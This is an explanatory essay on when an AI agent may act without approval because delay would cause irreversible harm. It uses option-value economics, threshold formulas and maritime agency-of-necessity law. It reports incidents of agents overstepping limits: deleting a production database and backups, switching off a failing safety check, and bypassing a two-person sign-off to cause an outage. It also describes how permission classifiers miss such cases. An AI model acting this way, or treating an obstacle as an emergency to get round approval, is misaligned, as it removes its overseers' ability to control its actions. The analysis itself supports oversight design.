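# Emergency Exceptions to Prior Approval: When an AI Agent May Act Because Waiting Would Do Irreversible Harm

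## Why agents wait for approval, and when waiting does the damage

An emergency exception to prior approval is a rule that lets an AI agent act without a person's approval when waiting for it would do serious irreversible harm. Many companies that build or run AI agents require them to ask before doing anything that can't be undone. This is sensible as long as waiting does no serious harm itself, which is true most of the time but not in some of the cases that matter most.

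An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that does things as well as writing answers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the actions serve goals a user has set. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for and whose approval it needs. The word comes from the law of agency, and AI developers use it in nearly the same sense. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, applies it both to the businesses that build on Claude and to the people who use what those businesses build. One agent can therefore have several principals, and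 not all of them have the authority to approve a given action.

### What an approval step looks like

Prior approval is a principal's permission for a particular action, given before the agent takes it. Microsoft's *Run modes* describes how this works for an agent that looks after cloud servers. In "review" mode, the agent investigates a fault, proposes a repair and waits for approval. In the page's example, an application has slowed down because it is short of memory. The agent proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows Approve and Deny buttons. Only people with an administrator role can approve. Microsoft separates approval from technical access, so an agent may be able to restart the application but still lack permission to do so.

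Asking for approval of everything works badly because people stop reading the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission prompts. The company also hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

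Human approval is thus increasingly reserved for a smaller set of more serious actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which the system forbids some actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong.

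### Why irreversible actions come first

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts a chatbot's factual error, which changes nothing by itself and which the reader can discard, with an agent's mistake, which can become a lasting change before anyone sees it. The 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected from public databases include a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Another agent, asked to tidy a desktop, deleted a folder of about fifteen years of family photographs.

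Checking afterwards is a poor substitute for asking first. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compared ways of supervising coding agents. One method let a command run, showed the agent what had changed, and left it to reverse any damage. In 102 dangerous runs, the agent reversed something in 66. Of the other 36, 33 ended in harm. In another comparison, this method led to slightly more harm than no approval at all (21.2% against 19.7%), because nobody can take back a password or access key once the agent has sent it out.

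Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, were irreversible. A typical case was an email to a customer. The figure is rough because Claude classified the calls and the data are from late 2025 and early 2026, but it suggests that a rule confined to irreversible actions would not have to interrupt an agent often.

Economists call the value of the information gained by postponing an irreversible choice "quasi-option value". The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, all writing in 1974, and explains it with a forest that its owner could clear for farmland. If the owner leaves the forest standing this year, they can still clear it next year, perhaps knowing by then whether it contains anything precious. If they clear it now, they would learn this too late to save it. An agent that asks before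 deleting a database is in the forest owner's position, and the information it waits for is what its principal wants.

### The assumption that doing nothing keeps the choice open

The argument for waiting works because the forest will still be there next year. If the forest is on fire, waiting is no longer the cautious choice. The OECD uses global warming as an example. Postponing costly action avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but the warming continues in the meantime and may be just as permanent. Acting and waiting can both have irreversible effects in such cases, and a rule based only on the effects of acting will get them wrong.

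Many approval systems have this blind spot. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for controlling agents inside companies. Approved actions go ahead and rejected ones end, but if nobody replies in time, the system terminates the action or holds it. Each organisation sets the details, but the design treats silence much like a refusal. One of its examples of an action needing approval is restarting a safety-critical industrial process, where doing nothing is not obviously the safe choice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar fallback in its coding agent. After repeated blocks by the automated check, the system normally refers the question to a person, but if the agent is running with no person to ask, the process shuts down.

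Waiting for approval is fine for a coding task, since the code will still be there in the morning. But waiting is itself something an agent does, and it has consequences. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) includes waiting, deferring and deliberately doing nothing in its theory as behaviours an agent selects. Askell and Carlsmith similarly argue that refusals are never trivially safe. Both points suggest that an agent is still involved when it waits, though neither shows that it should act without permission.

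Waiting can do irreversible harm in at least three ways, and the timing of the loss differs between them.

Waiting for approval can do irreversible harm when a deadline passes. Suppose an agent handles a woman's correspondence and has drafted her appeal against a benefits decision. The agent needs her consent to file it, but she is in hospital and her right to appeal lapses at midnight. Waiting does her no harm until then, but afterwards she can no longer appeal. The result is the same as if she had decided not to appeal, though she never made that decision.

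In some emergencies, the damage grows while the agent waits. If something is destroying files, an answer after ten minutes saves more than an answer after an hour, though even a late answer saves something. Huang and Zhou sketch an agent that handles alerts for a telephone network within a five-minute limit. It may fix minor faults by itself but must refer the most serious ones to a person. This rule makes sense because a wrong repair to a major fault could take down much of the network, but it also makes the agent wait in the cases where each minute of delay is likely to do the most damage.

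**An emergency goes unanswered.** A man who lives alone tells his household agent that his chest hurts and then stops replying. The agent may not share his address or medical details without his approval. No clock shows how long he has, and the principal whose consent the agent needs is the person who can no longer give it. Hospital triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, already treats delay as an injury in its own right. In Huang and Zhou's triage example, designers bias the system towards rating patients as more urgent, because sending a critically ill person to the waiting room is so much worse than the opposite mistake. (That system only advises a nurse. It does not act.)

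It is hard to say how often this happens with AI agents. Wang and colleagues distinguish twelve types of failure, and none of them is an agent waiting too long for permission. That is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. Incident databases collect things that systems did and that somebody reported, and people are more likely to report a deleted database than an appeal that nobody filed.

### The server at 03:00

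Suppose an AI agent runs a company's servers. At 03:00 it detects a program working through the files on one server and encrypting them. This looks like ransomware, an attack in which criminals make an organisation's data unreadable and demand payment for the key. The agent can disconnect the server from the network, which might stop the attack or at least keep it from reaching other machines, but company rules require approval first. The agent contacts the manager on call, who does not answer.

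The rule serves a purpose even here. Cutting off a server stops whatever customers and staff are doing on it, and though the agent can reconnect the machine later, some of the interrupted work may be lost for good. The agent also can't be certain this is an attack, because companies encrypt their own files for ordinary reasons and the program might be a legitimate job that nobody told it about. There are therefore two possible losses to compare. The delay loss is the irreversible loss suffered between the moment the agent could act and the moment an answer arrives, which here means the files destroyed during the wait. The mistaken-action loss is the loss caused if the agent acts when the principal would have refused. Which is larger depends partly on how fast the files are being destroyed and how soon the manager is likely to call back.

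The case is close to current practice. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a proposal by the software engineer Boris Tane to make AI agents the first responders when computer systems fail, with a tool for paging a human when they get stuck. Tane expects most teams not to do this, but he has started a company based on the idea. Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and the attack at 03:00 is both. If a customer follows that advice, its agent can see the attack but must wait for an administrator to approve a response.

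### Permission, exception and excuse

If the agent does cut off the server, its action could have any of three standings, and people easily confuse them.

The agent may have had advance authorisation, which is approval given beforehand for named actions under named conditions. For example, the company might have written a rule that the agent should disconnect a machine if a program on it encrypts more than a set number of files in a minute. The principal has already approved the action, so the agent is not making an exception and only has to establish that the conditions hold. Microsoft's "autonomous" mode works like this, with sub-agents that Microsoft describes as pre-approved to carry out repairs automatically.

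An emergency exception leaves more to the agent. The company has approved a rule that lets the agent act without asking if waiting would do serious irreversible harm, and the agent must judge whether this is such a case. The company has consented to the agent making that judgment, but has not specifically approved disconnection in these circumstances.

A plea of necessity involves no permission of either sort. The agent broke the rule to wait, and somebody argues afterwards that the breach was justified because waiting would have been worse. The company may well agree and be grateful. But an agent deciding what to do at 03:00 can't learn what it is allowed to do from forgiveness that comes later, and a company that relies on such forgiveness is in effect hoping that its agent will disobey at the right moments.

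The boundaries are unclear in practice, especially around advance authorisation. When Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the check let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It treated a remark that sounded like approval, or earlier approval of a similar action, as consent to something the user had never agreed to. An agent under time pressure could easily make the same mistake with a manager's remark from last month about "dealing with" attacks.

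Medicine and agency law are the main models for an emergency exception because both have a strict consent rule but allow exceptions when the person cannot be asked. Doctors need a patient's consent, but they may treat someone who arrives unconscious and would die before anyone could obtain it. Agency law developed the doctrine of agency of necessity around cases such as a ship's master whose cargo is perishing and who cannot reach its owner.

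If an emergency exception is too narrow, or the agent is too hesitant to use it, the agent will follow its instructions while the files are lost. If the exception is too loose, it replaces the approval rule, because an agent intent on finishing its task can treat almost any obstacle as an emergency. Agents already bypass safeguards without an emergency to cite. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent's software release failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with the check switched off. Wang and colleagues describe an Amazon agent that was assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a two-person sign-off, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. An emergency clause in its instructions might also have given it a justification for bypassing the sign-off.

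## Estimating whether delay costs more than a mistaken action

An agent needs a way to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a wrong action, because an emergency clause that any obstacle could trigger would be worse than no clause. Economists have studied a version of this problem since 1974, mostly with forests as the example.

### What an answer is worth

An analyst who doesn't know how valuable a forest will turn out to be usually compares its expected value, the probability-weighted average of its possible values, with the value of clearing the land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) both criticize this method for cases where the clearing can't be reversed. Using the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, Henry showed that replacing uncertain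 values with their averages leads to irreversible decisions too often, even when the decision-maker is indifferent to risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the reasoning in a model with two periods. At the start of the second period, the owner learns some unknown fact, θ (say, whether a valuable plant grows there), and can choose again if the trees are still standing. Write B(0, θ) for the second-period benefit of a standing forest and B(1, θ) for the benefit of a cleared one. The quasi-option value is then

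E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

where E means expected value. An owner who learns θ before choosing can expect the amount to the left of the minus sign. An owner who commits on the averages can expect only the amount to the right. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore it and choose as they would have done anyway.

The same calculation applies to an agent that could delete a company's old archive and save $10,000 in storage, with a 10% chance that the archive contains records worth $80,000. Deleting it today has an expected gain of $10,000 − $8,000 = $2,000, so based on expected gain alone, the agent should go ahead. Now suppose the agent asks first, and someone who knows the archive replies tomorrow. There is a 90% chance that the agent deletes the archive and the company gains $10,000, and a 10% chance that the agent keeps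 it and the company gains nothing. The expected gain is now $9,000, so the quasi-option value is $9,000 − $2,000 = $7,000.

That value comes entirely from what the agent learns by waiting, and the OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, gives one other reason to delay: the action itself might do more good later. Neither reason applies to the man with chest pain who has stopped replying. If he is unconscious, an agent that waits for his consent learns nothing from him, and treating him later does him no more good.

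### When waiting is irreversible too

Now suppose the archive's storage contract renews at midnight, for a fee the company can't get back. An answer is worth $7,000, so if the fee is $3,000, asking is still $4,000 better than deleting at once. If the fee is $9,000, the agent should delete the archive today, because waiting for the answer would cost more than the answer is worth.

The quasi-option value is $7,000 in both cases. It measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, but not the cost of waiting. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) separates this value of learning from the net value of preserving the asset, which a related measure from investment theory captures. An agent deciding whether to wait needs the net figure, which is minus $2,000 with the larger fee.

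Economists have studied this problem in the context of global warming. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) describes two opposite ways of being careful while the damage is still uncertain. A society might emit less now in case the damage proves permanent, or it might hold off buying pollution-control equipment in case the equipment proves a waste. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) calls the money spent on such equipment a sunk cost and the permanent damage avoided a "sunk benefit". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores the value of keeping either choice open. Leaving out the sunk cost biases it towards acting, and leaving out the sunk benefit biases it towards waiting, so acting now can be right even when the ordinary analysis shows costs exceeding benefits.

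According to *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006), a government should worry about bad news when pollution lasts for decades, because it could relax its limits if the news were good. It should also worry about good news if the equipment for reducing pollution lasts for decades, because companies would be stuck with machinery they never needed. The agent watching the server at 03:00 faces both risks, because the encryption could be an attack it should have stopped immediately or a scheduled job it should have left alone.

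No general result settles which concern should take priority. Kolstad found that the faster people expect to learn about the damage, the less they should emit now, but only when cutting emissions involves no sunk cost. With a sunk cost, the effect could go either way. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming does not meet the standard conditions for concluding that the prospect of learning favours early cuts. Their working-paper version also included an empirical model, in which expecting better information meant cutting less now for most of the values they tried. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, likewise says the economic irreversibility is often larger than the environmental one.

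These results are not a general argument for patience. Pindyck's models favour delay because adopting a policy commits society to a large sunk cost, whereas a short delay adds only the emissions from that period. But in a ransomware attack, a ten-minute wait might lose a company a large share of what it is trying to save, and then the same reasoning favours acting.

An agent gains from acting quickly only if its action would change the outcome. A similar condition holds in a model by Clarke and Reed, reviewed by Pindyck, in which pollution may cause a disaster that ends all welfare. People should pollute less now if the chance of disaster rises steeply with the amount of pollution, but more if the chance is the same whatever they do, because restraint would not reduce the risk.

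### A threshold for acting

An agent can't solve a model like that during an emergency, but it can make a much simpler comparison. Let p be the probability that the principal would approve the action if asked, L the loss from delay, and W the loss from a mistaken action.

If the agent waits, it loses L in the cases where the principal would have approved, so the expected loss is pL. If it acts, it loses W in the cases where the principal would have refused, so the expected loss is (1 − p)W. The agent should act when

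pL > (1 − p)W

and the two sides are equal when p = W/(W + L). That is the threshold. The larger the delay loss is compared with the mistaken-action loss, the less sure the agent needs to be.

The idea is old in computing. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) uses the same four outcomes (act or don't, and the suspicion is true or false) and a threshold probability for acting. The benefit of acting correctly shrinks as time passes. The agent can also spend time thinking, which can improve the decision, but losses continue in the meantime. An agent should therefore count its investigation as part of the delay.

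For the server, suppose that waiting for the manager would cost $300,000 in destroyed files, and that the manager would approve if this is an attack and refuse if it's a legitimate job. Then p is the probability of an attack. Disconnecting the server by mistake would cost $50,000 in interrupted work, so the threshold for disconnecting it is 50,000/350,000, or about 14%. Wiping the server by mistake would cost $2 million, so the threshold for wiping it is 2,000,000/2,300,000, or about 87%.

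An agent that is 20% sure of an attack should disconnect the server, even though it will be wrong four times out of five, because a missed attack does six times as much harm as an unnecessary disconnection. But 20% is far too low to justify wiping the server. Small or reversible steps are preferable because they do less harm when the agent is wrong, so it can take them with less certainty.

The formula relies on the generous assumptions that the awaited answer would be right, that acting now would prevent all of L, and that the agent knows how large L is.

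### Wrong answers, partial rescues and late replies

Waiting for an approver's answer is less useful when the answer may be wrong. Let p now mean the probability that a well-informed principal would approve, and let e be the probability that the actual principal approves an action they should have refused. Waiting then prevents only a share (1 − e) of the mistaken actions, and the threshold falls to (1 − e)W/((1 − e)W + L). The testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts approved about 86% of the dangerous commands. At that error rate, the threshold for wiping the server drops from 87% to about 48%. Wrong refusals would lower it further, since they add to the losses from waiting.

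Reviewers are likely to give poor answers in an emergency. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), review quality can fall when reviewers are short of time. Prompts can also be too technical for the reader or arrive after the decision that mattered, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026). A manager woken at 03:00 and asked about an encryption process will probably face at least one of these problems.

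Still, an agent should not make this adjustment itself. If it may discount its principal's answers because it expects them to be bad, it will soon have a reason never to ask. Approval also does more than supply information. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for dividing security work between people and AI, Ghanem (2026) argues that people keep the authority to decide what a system is for and must answer for what it does. That remains true even of a tired manager with poor judgement. A company that discovers its approvers accept every request without scrutiny should fix the approval process rather than let its agent wipe servers with only even odds of being right.

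Acting may also prevent only part of the loss L, because the attackers may have copied the files before encrypting them or the program may already have reached other machines. If acting would prevent only a share s of L, the threshold is W/(W + sL). The threshold for disconnecting the server is then 25% if doing so would save half the files at risk, about 63% if it would save a tenth of them, and 100% if it would save none, however severe the attack.

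Reply times are harder to estimate because the agent rarely knows when an answer will come. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes "urgency", where the loss keeps growing, as with the server, from a "deadline", where it jumps, as with the benefits appeal. For a deadline, the agent needs to estimate the chance that the answer will come too late. When the loss keeps growing, the agent has to average it over all the times the answer might come.

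The average loss from waiting can be very different from the usual loss. Suppose the program destroys files worth $5,000 every minute. Four times out of five, the manager calls back after ten minutes, by which time the company has lost $50,000. One time in five, the manager is asleep, and before anyone replies the program destroys everything on the server, worth $1.3 million. The average loss is $300,000, the figure used above. An agent that planned for the usual reply would put L at $50,000 and wait unless it was at least 50% sure of an attack.

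The agent can also wait ten minutes and then act if nobody has called, an option the simple formula leaves out. For disconnection, the expected loss from this plan is $50,000 × p + $10,000 × (1 − p), because the agent always loses ten minutes of files if the attack is real and makes a mistaken disconnection only if the manager is asleep. The results below compare this plan with acting at once and with waiting indefinitely.

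| | Disconnect the server | Wipe the server |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken-action loss | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Threshold from the simple formula | 14% | 87% |
| Keep waiting for an answer | below 4% | below 62% |
| Wait ten minutes, then act if there is no reply | 4% to 44% | 62% to 97% |
| Act at once | above 44% | above 97% |

So the agent that is 20% sure should not disconnect the server right away after all, because a good chance of an answer is worth ten minutes of losses. But if ten minutes pass without a reply, the agent can infer that the manager is asleep and that the remaining $1.25 million is at stake. It should then act even on a fairly weak suspicion.

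Agents have planned in this way for a long time, though not in emergencies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings and arranged speakers for a research group. When an assistant needed a decision from its user, the user might answer late or never. Earlier systems chose once between asking and deciding for themselves, which failed badly in an office full of people waiting for each other. Scerri and colleagues instead had the assistant plan a sequence of steps in advance. It might ask the user, tell the others that the meeting would start late, and then decide by itself if it still had no reply. In their experiments, the agent made more decisions alone as the penalty for handing them over increased. Some users wanted to rule out particular actions regardless of the calculation, so the researchers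 added constraints that let them. The stakes were mostly late meetings, so this work shows that the planning is feasible but provides little evidence about whether it's safe.

### Rare emergencies and high estimates

Everything so far depends on p, and an agent can easily get p badly wrong. Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, and the agent's alarm catches 95% of attacks but also goes off for 5% of harmless events. Out of 100,000 events, the alarm catches 95 of the 100 attacks and goes off for 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. When it goes off, the chance of a real attack is therefore 95 in 5,090, or about 2%, although an alarm like this seems reliable enough to justify even wiping the server.

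That is too low to justify any of the actions in the table. An agent that mistakes the alarm's 95% for the probability of an attack will wipe a server when it should have kept waiting.

More evidence helps a great deal if it really is more evidence. A second alarm of the same quality, making its mistakes independently, would raise the probability from 2% to about 27%. A third would raise it to about 87%. But two alarms that share a model or training data tend to be wrong about the same things. Ghanem makes this argument about AI systems that write software and AI systems that check it, and adds that buying them from different vendors doesn't guarantee independence, because vendors train on much of the same public material. An agent that asks another copy of itself for a second opinion has learned much less than the calculation above suggests. (An attacker who can forge one alarm may be able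 to forge three.)

An agent can act too often even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose p is 50% and a mistaken action would cost $120,000, so the agent should act only if the delay loss is more than $120,000. If the true delay loss is always $100,000, the agent should never act. But suppose its estimates come out at $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000 equally often. They average $100,000, yet the agent acts in the third of cases where it estimates $150,000. Its underestimates don't offset these errors, because they only lead it to wait, which it should do anyway.

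In practice, true losses vary and some high estimates are correct, so the effect is weaker, but it doesn't disappear. An agent that acts only when its estimate is high will act disproportionately on overestimates, especially if its estimates are noisy. The same is true for estimates of p.

Repeated estimates also make the problem worse if the agent acts the first time one crosses the threshold. In the example, an agent that made an independent estimate every minute for ten minutes would have about a 98% chance of estimating $150,000 at least once. Successive estimates are usually less independent than that because they draw on the same evidence, but an agent watching a slow emergency may make hundreds of them.

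The company can correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the average for similar cases, and pulling harder when the evidence is thin. It can also check the estimates against what happened. For example, when the agent put the probability of approval at about 30%, the principal should have agreed about 30% of the time. The check should include the occasions when the agent waited. The company should also check the occasions when the agent acted separately, because the overestimates are concentrated there.

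### Losses without a price and losses to other people

Losses in real cases have no given dollar values, and even deciding which ones count as irreversible is difficult. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. Even an hour of downtime can't be recovered. An agent looking for an irreversible loss to justify acting will always find one, so the rule must also depend on how serious the loss is.

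The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to L, so the agent doesn't strictly need prices. It only needs to judge how much worse one loss is than the other. For the man whose chest hurts, the choice is between giving an ambulance service his address and medical details without his consent, and leaving him without help. If going without help would be 100 times worse for him than the breach of privacy, the agent should call once the chance that he would approve reaches about 1%. Most people would find it much easier to agree on a rough ratio than on the price of a life.

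Some would reject the ratio altogether. The man might have a reason for keeping his illness secret that no benefit to his health could outweigh, and then multiplying the two harms by their probabilities would misrepresent what he wants. The agent can learn this only from the man, ideally before he is ill, and not by calculating more carefully.

Very large loss estimates cause the opposite problem. If an agent estimates the loss from delay at $1 billion, the probability threshold for disconnecting the server falls to 0.005%, and the threshold for wiping it to 0.2%. Any alarm would then justify either action, including the one that is right 2% of the time. Agents also have the least experience to help them correct estimates of extreme losses. It seems sensible to set a minimum probability for each type of action, below which the agent must wait however large the estimated loss. This rule will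 sometimes lead to the wrong decision, but without it anyone could get the agent to act by telling it a sufficiently frightening story.

The calculation has also treated every loss as the principal's own. Suppose a clinic uses the company's server to look up prescriptions. Cutting off the server would harm patients, and the agent judges that harm to be as serious as a $400,000 loss. The loss from a mistaken action then rises from $50,000 to $450,000, and the threshold rises from 14% to 60%. An agent should count this harm in full, because the company can accept risks to its own business but not risks to the clinic's patients.

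Delay can also hurt outsiders. The attack might spread to the company's suppliers, who would want the agent to act. The agent may include their losses in L, but p is still the probability that its own principal would approve. If the company would refuse to disconnect the server for its suppliers' sake, p is close to zero and the agent can't use an emergency exception to do so. There may be a moral case for protecting the suppliers anyway, but the agent would then be overriding its principal, and a rule for when the principal can't be reached shouldn't settle whether it may do that.

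### Which published criteria count time

Several published rules for when an agent should ask a person do not account for time. Huang and Zhou's approval gate considers only reversibility and damage. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) has the agent refer a decision to a person if the agent's confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost is over budget. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that refers a decision stops work until the approver responds. These rules in effect set L to zero in the formula, which makes the threshold 100%, so the agent waits no matter how fast the files are disappearing.

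The tests in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) record how long people take to approve a request, how long they take to acknowledge a handover and gain competent control, and what the agent does during the delay. A company would need these figures to estimate L, although they don't determine when an agent may act. Few of the other criteria would lead a company to collect them.

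Ghanem goes further and makes time one of five criteria for deciding how much an agent may do alone, along with the severity of a mistake, whether it can be reversed, whether something independent can check the work, and whether an adversary can influence it. Ghanem measures time pressure as the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent person needs for review. If the decision must be made within five minutes and a proper review takes fifteen, the ratio is one third, and a person doesn't have time to review each action properly before approving it.

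This test is practical and easier to apply than an estimate of L, but it suits deadlines better than spreading losses, which have no single moment when the window closes. It also includes the time needed to review the question but not the time needed to reach the reviewer. A manager might need only five minutes to decide about the server, but if the manager will be asleep for another four hours, a twenty-minute window will close before the review can begin.

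For cases where there is no time for review, Ghanem proposes that an accountable person approve a set of actions in advance, all reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The agent may take those actions immediately. Disconnecting a live server qualifies if the company has tested an automatic way of restoring it. If an action outside the set can't wait for approval, the agent may not take it.

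The formula would let an agent wipe the server if it were sure enough, which Ghanem's rule never allows. Because an agent can easily overestimate its own certainty, the stricter rule is better for a company that could disconnect the machine instead. The rule would work less well outside software security, the field Ghanem wrote it for. The household agent can't take back a man's medical details once it has sent them to an ambulance crew, so the rule would stop it from sending them unless he had approved this in advance, and he would be left waiting.

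## Trying to reach the principal first

The principal's reply time depends partly on the agent. An agent that calls one phone number and gives up will find its principal unreachable much more often than one that tries everybody with authority to decide. A company that allows an emergency exception therefore has to decide how hard the agent must try to reach someone before acting. Courts have dealt with this question since the time of sailing ships, mostly through the doctrine of agency of necessity, which lets one person bind another without authority in an emergency when there is no practicable way to get instructions.

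### Ships' masters who could not ask

Typically, a ship's master was in a foreign port with a damaged ship and no money to repair it. The master could borrow on a bottomry bond, which gave the lender a claim on the ship and sometimes on its cargo. But the cargo belonged to merchants who might be weeks away by letter and might object when the lender came to collect.

The Court of Appeal's *Industrie Chemiche Italia Centrale v Alexandra G Tsavliris Maritime Co* (1990), usually called *The Choko Star*, quotes the older English cases and states the modern conditions. In one of the older cases, *The Onward* (1873), lenders lost their claim to the cargo because the master had not first communicated with the cargo owners. Sir Robert Phillimore explained that a master is always the agent for the ship, because the shipowner appoints him, but becomes the "involuntary agent" of the cargo owners only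 in cases of necessity. Otherwise, the cargo owners only have a contract with the shipowner to carry their goods.

In *The Choko Star*, Lord Justice Slade set out four conditions for a master to bind the cargo owners to a salvage contract, on which both sides agreed:

1. Salvage help is necessary.
2. There is no reasonably practicable way to reach the cargo owners, or to get instructions from them.
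3. The master or shipowner acts in good faith in the interests of the cargo.
4. The particular contract is a reasonable one to make.

All four conditions must hold. By the same standard, the agent watching the server at 03:00 could not claim necessity if the manager would have answered in time, even if the attack was real and disconnecting the server was sensible. It also could not claim necessity if it wiped the server when it could have disconnected it, even if the manager was out of reach.

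### How hard the master had to try

The law on obtaining instructions comes largely from cases that the cargo owners won. In *The Bonaparte* (1853), a master had pledged the cargo to pay for repairs. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from the Admiralty court, accepted that a master in distress need not always ask the cargo owners for instructions, or even try to. But he had to try if he could reasonably expect an answer "within a time not inconvenient with reference to the circumstances". The judges considered the distance between Sweden and England and how long it took before the repairs were done, and held that this master, who apparently had plenty of time to write, had failed in his duty.

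Ten years later, in *Cargo ex Hamburg* (1863), the Privy Council again refused to enforce a bond against cargo because the master had had a reasonable opportunity to ask its owners. Lord Kingsdown explained that the master becomes the owners' agent because they "have no means of expressing their wishes". If they do have the means, he has no authority over their goods, however badly the ship needs repair. Lord Kingsdown said the case for asking is clearest when the cargo has a single owner, whom the master knows and who lives in or near the country where the ship lies. Messages are also fast and reliable, the cargo will keep, and the loan is so large that it's sure to fall on the cargo. If all of this is reversed, the master need not ask, and anything in between depends on the circumstances.

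This test can be met even when the owner can be reached. For example, a merchant might take six weeks to reply about fruit that will rot in two. Agency of necessity therefore suits AI agents better than one might expect, because their principals are usually slow to reply rather than unreachable.

*The Choko Star* shows what an agent can miss by not asking the principal. In May 1986, the ship ran aground with its cargo in the River Parana in Argentina. Three days later, the master signed a standard salvage agreement, whose printed terms made him the agent of the cargo owners as well as the shipowner. The salvors refloated the ship, and it completed its voyage. The cargo owners accepted that they would have owed the salvors a reward under general maritime law, but denied that the master's contract bound them. They also complained that he had hired European salvors with no crew or equipment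 in Argentina instead of local tugs.

The salvors argued that any reasonable contract would bind the cargo owners, even if the master had not asked their representative, who was standing on the ship. The trial judge agreed that the master had authority to make reasonable contracts for the cargo, but the Court of Appeal did not. Lord Justice Parker imagined cargo owners who knew of experienced local salvors with good prices. Nobody could suppose that these owners would have told the master in advance that he need not consult them. In the server case, the manager may know that the encryption program is tonight's backup, so asking could resolve the problem as well as get permission.

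The salvors objected that the rule put them in an impossible position, because they could not safely help until they knew whether the master had tried to ask the cargo's owner. Parker replied that many emergencies leave no time to ask, and that a master may not even know who owns the cargo. He and Slade both accepted that giving masters a wider power might be better, and mentioned Article 6 of the 1989 Salvage Convention, which does so. The Merchant Shipping Act 1995 has since given that article the force of law in the United Kingdom. A master can now sign a salvage contract for the cargo without asking, so Parliament has replaced a case-by-case test with something close to advance authorisation for one well-understood kind of emergency.

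An agent may also be honestly wrong about whether it can ask. *Burns Philp and Company Limited v Gillespie Brothers Proprietary Limited* (1947), a High Court of Australia case, concerned a ship carrying flour to Singapore in February 1942. Naval orders diverted the ship to Batavia (now Jakarta), and Singapore fell to the Japanese a week after the ship reached Batavia. The master decided to turn back. He asked at the naval control office whether he could send a message to Sydney, and an officer told him, wrongly, that the armed services had taken over communications and were not accepting private messages. Wartime rules also stopped him from using the ship's radio. He sailed without contacting the owners of the flour, and the shipowner later charged them freight for the return voyage.

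The court rejected the charge by four judges to one, on the ground that the master had made the voyage to save ship and cargo together rather than to preserve the flour, so the result did not depend on his failure to communicate. An AI agent could easily repeat his mistake by treating one error message as proof that nobody can be reached. The ship also spent three days at Fremantle on the way back, and nobody gave the owners a chance to say whether they wanted their flour unloaded there. An agent that acts without approval because it can't reach its principal should try again as soon as contact is possible.

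### Binding the principal and being repaid

In *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981), the House of Lords separated two legal questions that courts had often confused. The *Winson* ran onto a reef in the South China Sea in January 1975 with a cargo of wheat. Salvors took 15,429 tonnes of it to Manila and paid to store it under cover, because it would have spoiled quickly in the open. The cargo owner knew this but gave no instructions. The salvors later claimed $110,982 in expenses.

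The Court of Appeal thought the salvors had to show that they could not have communicated with the owner, but Lord Diplock disagreed. If the warehouse had sued the cargo owner directly for its charges, its claim would have depended on the salvors' power to make a contract on the owner's behalf. This power, called agency of necessity, requires an inability to communicate. But the salvors had made the storage contracts in their own name and only wanted their money back. For this it was enough that the owner knew the situation and gave no instructions. As *The Winson* explains, people who already hold someone else's goods have a duty to take reasonable care of them, and this duty gives them a right to recover the reasonable cost.

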